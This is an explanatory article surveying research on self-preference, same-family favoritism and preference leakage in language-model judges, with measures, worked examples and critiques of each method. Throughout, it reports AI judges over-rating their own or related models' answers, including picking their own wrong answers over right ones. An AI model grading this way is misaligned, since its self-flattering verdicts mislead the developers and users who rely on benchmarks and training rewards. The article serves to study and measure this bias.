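# Self-preference and same-family favoritism in LLM judges

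## How language models judge other models, and what self-preference means

Developers of language models often use one model, the judge, to grade the output of another, the candidate. A judge grading its own output may favor it over the output of other models, which researchers call self-preference. Same-family favoritism is the related tendency to favor models from the same developer and model line as the judge. Model judges now replace human graders in much of the testing and training of language models, so either tendency can move a candidate up a ranking or affect what a new model learns.

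A request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no answer key, and human grading is slow and expensive. Using language models as judges became more common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of human graders. On pairs of answers where both GPT-4 and the human expert picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time. Human experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

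That figure makes judges look more reliable than they are, because two graders who guess will also agree fairly often. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the same set of questions and corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdicts 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Judges are still widely used, and the paper cites hundreds of documented deployments in industry. Newer models also still show self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer medical questions and rank the results. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

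### One judging call from start to finish

A judging call is a single request to a model. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for comparing two answers begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The user's question follows, then the two answers, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The prompt doesn't identify the models that wrote them. The judge replies with a short explanation and ends with its verdict, the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets so that a program can find it.

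The program could simply record the letter, but there is more to be had. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, read off these probabilities just after the opening brackets, at the point where the verdict letter is due. They turn them into a score:

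score of answer A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the judge gives the token "A" a probability of 0.60 and the token "B" 0.20, with most of the rest on the letter for a tie. Answer A then scores 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 and answer B scores 0.25. The calculation leaves out the probability of a tie, and the two scores always add up to one. The score distinguishes a judge at 0.51 from one at 0.99, while a verdict alone would count both as the same win for A. The score depends on the explanation, because the judge writes the explanation before the letter. If the judge ignores the required format and gives no letter, Wataoka and colleagues exclude the call.

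A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 called the first answer more detailed in both orders. Researchers deal with this by order swapping, which means showing the judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite places, and averaging the two scores. A preference for the first answer then cancels out because it helps each answer once.

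The amount of position bias to cancel depends heavily on the judge. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, meaning one of the two positions won about 69% of the time with Qwen as judge. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, still had a gap of 0.083.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another and found that swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. They count these pairs as ties, and they point out that this discards any real preference the judge had along with the position effect.

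### Comparisons, scores and rubrics

The call described above is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge gets two answers and picks the better one. Some studies have the judge produce a full ranking instead. Ansari and colleagues, for example, show each judge eight answers at once.

In direct scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a number, from 1 to 10 in the prompt of Zheng and colleagues. Token probabilities can also refine this score. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and average the five possible ratings, each weighted by its probability. If a judge puts 0.1 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.3 on "5", the weighted rating is 4.2, while the judge's most likely output is 4.

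The choice between these formats depends partly on how many calls to the judge each one needs. Comparing every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 calls per question, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while direct scoring takes 20. But Zheng and colleagues note that direct scoring can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge changes.

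In rubric grading, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list written in advance for the task. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, uses Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and 15 criteria per task. Each call contains one answer and one criterion, and the judge returns pass or fail. Because the judge sees only one criterion at a time, it cannot overlook a failure on one because of a success on another. A formula then combines the 15 results into a score.

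A program could check some criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas", while others, such as tone, are more subjective. Criteria can also be negative, so that an answer loses points by meeting them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, work with all three formats. They explain that rubrics are appealing because the prompt contains only one answer, so order can't distort the verdict, and the judge chooses only yes or no, so it has no numeric scale to apply unevenly. Whether these features also eliminate self-preference needs testing.

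### What the verdicts are for

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows an earlier survey in dividing the uses of LLM judges into evaluating models, improving them and creating data. In evaluation, the familiar use, a benchmark such as *KWBench* gives many models the same tasks, has one judge grade all the answers, and publishes the total scores.

Developers use judges to select the texts a new model will learn from. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that collects four answers to each prompt from a pool of models and has GPT-4.1 judge them. The best answer becomes the "chosen" example and the worst becomes the "rejected" one, and training pushes the new model toward the first and away from the second. The pipeline deliberately draws some answers from weaker models to create a clear gap between best and worst. GPT-4.1's preferences therefore shape the training data, whether or not they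 reflect quality.

A judge can also score answers during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to increase its reward. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) takes eight answers to each prompt and uses GPT-5.4 Mini to check each answer against every criterion in a rubric. The reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance, minus deductions for specified faults, with a minimum of zero.

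Some developers let the model in training grade itself, so the judge and the candidate are the same model throughout. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model judges its own responses with a separate call for each criterion, and the reward is the average of the yes-or-no verdicts. Each call includes the task and the response but not the reasoning that led to the response. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that cannot be checked automatically, the model grades its own answers against a rubric, and training improves both its answers and its grading. The stated benefit is that this requires little human labeling.

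### Itself, a sibling, or a student

Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a model favoring its own outputs over texts by other models and by people. They use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote the text and is now grading it under a different prompt. The definition does not assume that the model has any notion of itself or knows whose text it is reading. A judge might favor its own answer simply because it gives higher scores to short sentences and also writes them.

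Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Researchers test for it by showing the model two texts and asking which one it wrote, or by showing it a single text and asking whether it wrote it. A model could recognize its own text without favoring it when grading, or the reverse, so experiments are needed to determine whether self-recognition contributes to self-preference.

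A judge can also favor other models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues define this favoritism as the extra support a candidate gets from a judge in the same model family, compared with what judges from other families give that candidate. No judge in their study grades its own output. Without the comparison to other families, a family of strong models would appear to favor its own members merely because they write good answers.

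The third possibility involves training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model has generated. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the student's score can be inflated when the judge is related to the model that generated the text. The student picks up habits of style, format and wording from the generator, and the judge tends to score those habits highly, so the student gets a higher score than an equally skilled but unrelated judge would give it. The paper calls this inflation preference leakage and lists three ways the generator and the judge can be related: they may be the same model, one may descend from the other through further training or through training on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family.

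With GPT-4o in the judge's seat, the cases line up like this:

| GPT-4o judges an answer written by... | Relation to the judge | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | itself | self-preference |
| another GPT model | a sibling | same-family favoritism |
| a Mistral model trained on answers from GPT-4o or another GPT model | a student of the judge or of a sibling | preference leakage |

The student in the bottom row comes from a different company, and its name does not show the connection. Since most developers do not disclose their training data, someone who reads only the names on a benchmark would assume that the judge and the candidate are unrelated.

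Relationships between real models are less clear-cut than those in the table. Pombal and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same family, such as the 27-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. But they add that most models are probably related to some degree, because they were trained on similar data or on one another's outputs, and that how to measure relatedness is still an open question.

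Usage also varies between papers. Pombal and colleagues use "self-preference bias" only when a judge unjustly favors its own outputs or those of models in its family. The definition from Panickssery and colleagues applies whether or not the preference is deserved. It is the more useful starting point because it includes cases where a judge prefers its own answer and is right.

### The blue items

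Wataoka and colleagues give an example that shows why it is hard to settle which answer is better. A user wrote "list the blue items" without saying which ones. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user. It then listed ten common blue things and asked for more context in case the user wanted a more precise list. GPT-3.5 Turbo said "Sure" and listed ten blue things, five of which were also on GPT-4's list.

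The human verdict went to GPT-3.5's direct list. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose that list as well. GPT-4 chose its own answer, disclaimer included.

Wataoka and colleagues call this a typical case of self-preference bias, but they consider both answers high quality and attribute the difference to style and policy (a model's settled way of handling a request). Both judges picked their own answer, but only GPT-4 looks biased, because only GPT-4 disagreed with the human verdict. That verdict is weak evidence on its own because the example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the person who asks the question also votes on the two replies.

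GPT-4 may have favored the answer because GPT-4 wrote it. Or it may prefer answers with caveats, and would have picked the cautious one whoever wrote it. That preference would still bias a benchmark toward GPT-4, but it would need a different fix. The cautious answer may also have been better. The request does seem to refer to particular items, so an answer that points out the assistant cannot see them arguably fits the request better than one that starts with blue jeans.

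A single pair of answers can't show whether a judge favors itself. Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, when they noticed that some judges seemed to favor their own answers on MT-Bench, their set of test questions. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology but did not say whether the models had it, because their data were limited and the differences were small. A controlled test would have required rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

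## Measuring self-preference on open-ended tasks

The simplest measure of self-preference is the self-win rate, which is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a rival's. This rate can't reveal bias on its own, because it depends on the quality of the judge's answers as well as any bias toward them. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had a self-win rate of 99.4%, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, and their average rank across all eight judges was 1.89. Qwen 3.8 27B had a self-win rate of only 18.8%, but its answers had the worst average rank in the study, 6.99, and it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

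Ansari and colleagues get around this by having different judges rank the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the rank bias is +2. Opus has a rank bias of +0.97 and Qwen 3.8 27B has one of +0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-win rate is ten points lower than Opus's, but its rank bias is +2.94.

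This doesn't prove that Opus is the fairer judge. The published averages imply that the other seven judges ranked Opus at about 2.0, so Opus could have raised its own rank by at most about one place, and it raised it by nearly that much. The other judges ranked Sol's answers lower, which left Sol more room to move them up.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so measuring a judge's bias requires a reference judgment instead. Ansari and colleagues used the judgments of the other models in their study. Earlier researchers used human votes, a panel of neutral models, and trained raters.

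### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, along with the users' votes. Eight of the models that wrote answers also served as judges. For every pair that included the judge's own answer, the researchers compared the judge's choice with the vote and calculated

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer | people preferred the rival's)

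The vertical bar means "given that". The formula adapts equal opportunity, a test from research on fair classifiers. For example, a program that screens job applicants should recognize qualified people equally often in every group. A judge that treats both answers alike scores 0, one that always picks itself scores 1, and one that always picks the rival scores −1.

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight judges:

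| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| People preferred the rival's answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time (1,852 of 1,960) when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time (118 of 278) when they preferred the other answer. The bias is the difference between these rates, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520.

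GPT-4's self-preference looks much milder in the totals. It picked itself in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and people picked it in 1,960 (87.6%). The gap of 0.520 is so large mainly because people preferred the rival in only 278 pairs. A hundred or so disagreements are a large share of those 278 pairs but a small share of the 1,960.

A hypothetical second crowd of voters could pick GPT-4's answers exactly as often as the first crowd and disagree with the first crowd on 268 pairs, as GPT-4 did. Because both crowds pick GPT-4 equally often, the disagreements would split evenly, 134 in each direction. The second crowd would then agree with the first on 1,826 of the 1,960 pairs where the first preferred GPT-4's answer (0.932) and on 144 of the 278 where it preferred the other answer (0.518). The gap of 0.414 is about four fifths of GPT-4's bias score, even though these voters have no stake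 in GPT-4. A judge that never read the answers, and picked GPT-4 nine times out of ten because GPT-4 usually wins, would score 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

The same arithmetic makes the score negative for a model that usually loses. Three small open models (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) did get negative scores, which Wataoka and colleagues interpret as a tendency of the models to underestimate their own outputs. The scores could be negative at least partly because people rarely voted for these models.

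### A panel of neutral models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare overall win rates. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge:

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for the same answers

The panel consists of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the majority decides. None of the three is from the same family as the main judges under test, which are open-weight Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. If the human voters from Chatbot Arena replaced the panel, GPT-4's counts in the table above would give a DBG score of just 2.3 points.

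The choice of baseline can change whether a judge appears to overrate or underrate its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. That is higher than the 50.0% Llama gave Qwen on the same answers, which suggests slight favoritism, but lower than the panel's 54.5%, which suggests Qwen slightly underrated itself.

Behind the score is a simple model of how a judge chooses. Let δ be the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let b be the bonus that the judge adds for its own answer. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns the sum into a probability:

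P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

A fair judge has no bonus, so its probability is σ(δ), and the DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all questions. Subtracting σ(δ) removes the direct effect of quality, but the effect of a given bonus on the score still depends on how evenly matched the two models are. With b = 0.5 and two equally good answers, the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, for a DBG score of 12 points. If its answers are much better (δ = 3), it picks them 97.1% of the time instead of 95.3%, for a score of less than 2 points.

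Chen and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three sets: AlpacaEval (general requests), a German-to-English translation set, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each judge compared its own answers with another model's, seeing each pair in both orders. Models showed bias even before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training did not generally increase the bias, and in one comparison on AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 25.6 points to 0.2.

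Bias also seemed to shrink as models got larger. The researchers paired Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion had a score of 2.1. They concluded that larger models make fairer judges.

Random judging could also explain the 41.7 points. A model that small may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, and a judge that picks at random gives itself half the wins. If the panel gives the model an 8% win rate, random picking alone produces a DBG score of 42.

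Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on the data that Chen and colleagues released. They took the questions on which the panel had ruled against the judge's answer, and measured the average probability the judge gave to its own losing answer. Then they swapped in an answer by another model that had also lost to the same opponent, and measured again. If the judge is merely confused, the two numbers should match. These are their results for the Qwen judges, again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent:

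| Size of Qwen2.5 judge | Probability given to its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge gives a losing answer about a 50% chance of winning whoever wrote it, so its apparent bias is noise. Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes favor their own answers, so the corrected self-preference increases with judge size, reversing the apparent trend. The correction is imperfect because a strong model may lose narrowly on a question where the substitute loses badly, which gives the judge a good reason to treat the two differently. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall,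 but they acknowledge that graded quality is harder to match on subjective tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They removed the reasoning and showed the judge only the final answers. All three models in this table descend from Qwen2.5-32B, and their opponent was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Judge | Win rate it gave itself | Win rate from the panel | DBG score |
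|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no special reasoning training) | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 |

So reasoning models aren't automatically fairer. The results also don't show that QwQ is the least biased of the three by any real margin. Its answers nearly always beat Llama's, which leaves little room for a bonus to show. If we invert the sigmoid, with the simplifying assumption that the quality gap is the same on every question, QwQ's 0.6 points correspond to a bonus of about 0.09, compared with 0.11 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Those 0.6 points also amount to only three of the 500 questions.

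Small differences like these also depend on the accuracy of the panel. Chen and colleagues had people compare answers by two Llama models on 100 questions. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and people gave it 63%. On individual questions, the panel and the people agreed 74% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.43 after correcting for chance. The DBG score uses only overall win rates, so the three-point gap is the relevant comparison. An error of that size in the panel's win rate would still be larger than the DBG scores of several of the bigger models.

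### Expert ratings and a regression

Another problem with comparing a judge's scores directly with human scores is that some judges are stricter than others. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (on a scale of 0 to 5) than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it was even stricter with other models' answers.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle strictness with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once. Their model of the score that judge j gives to one answer is

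score = α + δ_j + β_j × human rating + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + ε

α is a common starting level, and δ_j raises or lowers it for a lenient or strict judge (δ_j is unrelated to the quality gap δ above). β_j measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so the self-bias γ_j is the number of extra points a judge gives its own answer over an unrelated model's answer that humans rated equally. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer. The last two terms account for differences between the qualities being rated and for random error.

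The researchers illustrate this with an invented judge that has β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, leaving out the other terms. If two answers both have a human rating of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

For the real data, nine models answered 596 summarization and question-answering prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source text. The same nine models then scored all the answers.

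GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over-rated their own answers. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B under-rated itself, mostly because it gave its own answers low marks for faithfulness, though human raters saw little difference in faithfulness between the models. The over-rating was small, about 0.02, but the models' average scores were so close that this was comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

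These findings held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, dropped the weakest models, or switched to a regression suited to rating scales. Most judges showed more self-bias on question answering than on summarization.

The human ratings are the weak point. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.28. It was 0.47 for helpfulness but only 0.15 for faithfulness.

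Noise in the human ratings biases γ. If half of the variation in the ratings is noise, the regression gives them only half the weight it should, and about half of any real difference in quality ends up in γ. A judge that scores accurately will then appear to over-rate itself if it writes better answers than its rivals, and to under-rate itself if it writes worse ones. This fits the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B well, but fits GPT-3.5 Turbo less well, since that was one of the older and weaker models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from models outside the families under comparison, so noise is less likely to be the full explanation.

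### Comparing only answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to control for answer quality before the judge compares answers. They had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote no answers, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. They treat two answers to the same question as equal in quality if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.

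Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge picked the same answer both times. They did the same with equal pairs by other models, naming one answer in each pair as the target, and subtracted:

bias = rate of picking its own answer both times − rate of picking the target both times

The second rate matters because judges differ in how often the order of the answers sways them. Llama-3.2-3B almost always chose by position. It picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, but it picked the target just as rarely, so its bias was close to zero.

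| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 (rounded) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored the answers of others, and three were near zero. The average quality of a model's answers did not predict its bias. Some models judged too poorly for their bias scores to mean much. GLM-4.5-Air, for example, chose correctly only 52% of the time on pairs where one answer was clearly better. The extreme results for LongCat and Claude held under both stricter and looser definitions of "equal".

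As Yang and colleagues define it, the subtraction doesn't cancel a judge's general taste in style or length, although they say it does. In every pair of outside answers, each answer serves once as the target, so the second rate is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes and writes bullet points will pick its own answers more often than that, even if it would treat anyone else's bullet points the same way.

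### When the reference judgment is biased

All of these methods measure the distance between a judge and a reference. For small biases, the model behind the DBG score makes this explicit:

measured bias ≈ judge's bias − reference's bias

Suppose a model deserves to win half of its comparisons but gives itself 60% when it is the judge. A fair panel would give it 50%, so the measured bias would be 10 points. A panel that shares most of the model's preferences might give it 58%, leaving a measured bias of only 2 points. If the panel instead penalizes the model's style and gives it 45%, the measured bias is 15 points.

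Chen and colleagues assume that the biases of their three panel members are small or cancel out. But three language models with similar training may well share a bias, which a majority vote would preserve. Roytburg and colleagues, who reuse the panel, warn that its verdicts may contain biases unrelated to authorship and call for human labels. Human voters also have preferences, and if they unduly disliked caveats like the one in GPT-4's blue-items answer, their votes would raise GPT-4's bias score.

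Yang and colleagues face the same problem, because they use GPT-5 and Gemini scores to decide which answers are equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.229 could mean that it underrates its own answers, or that GPT-5 and Gemini rate them too highly and Claude correctly prefers the alternatives. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and agreed with the automatic labels of "equal" or "unequal" on 79.8% of pairs. That supports the labels in general, but it can't rule out a consistent error in favor of one model.

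The measurement cannot detect a preference that the judge and the reference share. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. If all eight judges favor long answers equally, comparing their ranks for the same answer will not reveal that preference, but a benchmark that uses any of them will still reward length.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided part of this dispute by having models judge selections, which have no prose style, instead of written answers. When authorship was hidden, self-preference disappeared, and a small bias against their own selections remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This suggests that much of the self-preference in other studies comes from the style or quality of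 the text. However, judging selections is very different from grading an essay.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated self-bias from a judge's scores. If the human raters used as the reference for that estimate undervalue something that the judge is right to reward, the subtraction makes the scores worse.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own medical answers three places higher than the other judges do. Ansari and colleagues can't yet say whether it overrates the answers or the other judges underrate them, because their physician review isn't finished. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a test program can settle such a disagreement.

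## Separating justified from harmful self-preference

An answer key separates two kinds of self-preference. If a judge prefers its own answer and only that answer is right, the preference is justified. If only the rival's answer is right, the preference is harmful. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used this distinction to test whether strong models favor themselves because they write better answers. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who devised the DBG score.)

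The judges were eleven open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters: five sizes of Qwen2.5, four Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Using the same seven makes the judges comparable, since a judge compared only with weak models has good reason to prefer its own answers. The questions came from MATH500 (500 math problems), MMLU (1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks, scored by running the code).

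The judges saw each pair in both orders and replied with a single letter: A, B, or T for a tie. They did not reason before answering, and in a follow-up test, reasoning lowered harmful self-preference. If one order produced a tie and the other a winner, the researchers recorded the winner, and if the two orders produced different winners, they recorded a tie.

### Two measures with different denominators

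Both measures use only the comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers is right:

justified share = times the judge picked its own right answer / times it picked its own answer

harmful rate = times the judge picked its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

The paper calls these the "legitimate self-preference ratio" and the "harmful self-preference propensity". The researchers calculate each one separately for each of the seven rivals and then average the results.

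A judge can have both a high justified share and a high harmful rate. In an invented example, a strong model is right in 190 of 200 such comparisons and wrong in 10. As judge, it picks its own answer in 185 of the 190 and in 8 of the 10. Its justified share is 185/193, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 8/10, or 80%. A judge that always picked itself without reading the answers would still have a justified share of 190/200, or 95%, so a high share mostly reflects how often the model is right.

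When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own MATH500 answers against Mistral-7B's, it picked its own every time it was wrong and Mistral was right, a harmful rate of 100%. Its justified share was still 99.1% because it was rarely wrong.

### Results on math, knowledge and code

Models that were more accurate on a task preferred their own answers more often overall, with a correlation of about 0.8 on all three benchmarks. Most of this preference was justified. On MATH500, the justified share was 97.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and 96.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. On MMLU and MBPP+, it was between 81% and 89% for these two models.

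Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that models with higher task accuracy were more accurate judges: they more often picked the right answer when only one was right. The correlation was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Part of this correlation comes from the test design, because every comparison included the judge's own answer. A model that is usually right and always picks its own answer would therefore count as an accurate judge.

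The harmful rate was high for some of the same models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 86% of such cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Those averages hide large differences between rivals:

| Rival with the right answer | Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer, MATH500 | Same, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 92% |
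| Phi-3.5 | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral-Small | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 21% |

On MMLU, Qwen rejected every right answer from Llama-3.2-1B but only a fifth of GPT-4o's. A judge that responded only to authorship would reject both at the same rate, so the text of the rival's answer clearly matters too. A very small model may reach the right option through a poor explanation, and a judge that relies on the explanation will then pick the wrong answer. The averages also give every rival equal weight, although a 72-billion-parameter model seldom fails a problem that a 1-billion-parameter model solves. Some of those failures may be right answers that the checking program rejected because of their format.

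Chen, Wei and colleagues report that stronger models have higher harmful rates, and they interpret this as overconfidence. On MATH500, the pattern comes mainly from the Qwen family, where the rate rose from 57% in the smallest model to 86% in the largest. The rates for the four Llama models stayed between 29% and 39% with no clear trend. On MMLU, the rate rose with size in both families, and on MBPP+ the correlation was weak.

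In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge overall than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, but a less accurate one on the questions DeepSeek-V3 had answered wrongly.

### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

The harmful rate comes entirely from questions the judge got wrong. Roytburg and colleagues object that a judge that could not solve a question may also be unable to grade it. Its vote for its own wrong answer could be a guess or a repeat of the same mistake.

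Other experiments support the premise. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had analysts with finance degrees mark 1,200 answers by six models to math, reasoning and finance questions, and compared their marks with those of model judges. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time, its agreement score with the analysts was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. Phi-4's scores were 0.48 and 0.07. Yi 1.5 34B was an exception, with low agreement on both groups of questions. When the prompt included a correct answer written by a person, GPT-4o's score on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.21 to 0.67, which suggests that it had mainly lacked the solution. Most of the answers came from other models, so any preference GPT-4o had for its own text can explain little of its lower agreement on those questions.

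A judge that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues found a math problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately but whose answers it graded incorrectly, because the answers in the prompt misled it.

Roytburg and colleagues define the overall bias as the average vote a judge gives its own answers minus the share of comparisons its answers deserve to win. They then split it into two parts:

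bias = (1 − accuracy) × own vote when wrong − accuracy × (1 − own vote when right)

"Own vote" is the probability the judge gives to its own answer, and "accuracy" is how often that answer is the better of the two. The judge overrates its own answers when own vote is higher than accuracy and underrates them when it is lower.

A judge with an accuracy of 0.7 might give its own answer a vote of 0.9 when that answer is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. Its average vote for its own answers is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, so the bias is 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11. The formula gives the same result, with 0.18 of unearned credit minus 0.07 of missing credit.

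Now suppose the judge also gives 0.5 to another model's wrong answer. Then only 0.10 of the 0.6 it gives its own wrong answer comes from favoring itself, because any wrong answer would have received the other 0.5. If the judge treated its own wrong answers like everyone else's, its average vote for its own answers would be 0.78 and the measured bias would fall from 0.11 to 0.08, so favoring itself accounts for only 0.03 of the bias.

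### The substitute-answer control

Roytburg and colleagues estimate that difference for real judges with the swap they used on the AlpacaEval data above. For each question the judge got wrong and the rival got right, they take the probability the judge gives to its own answer and subtract the probability it gives to another model's wrong answer put in its place. If several other models got the question wrong, they average over their answers. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference, the excess, is reliably above zero.

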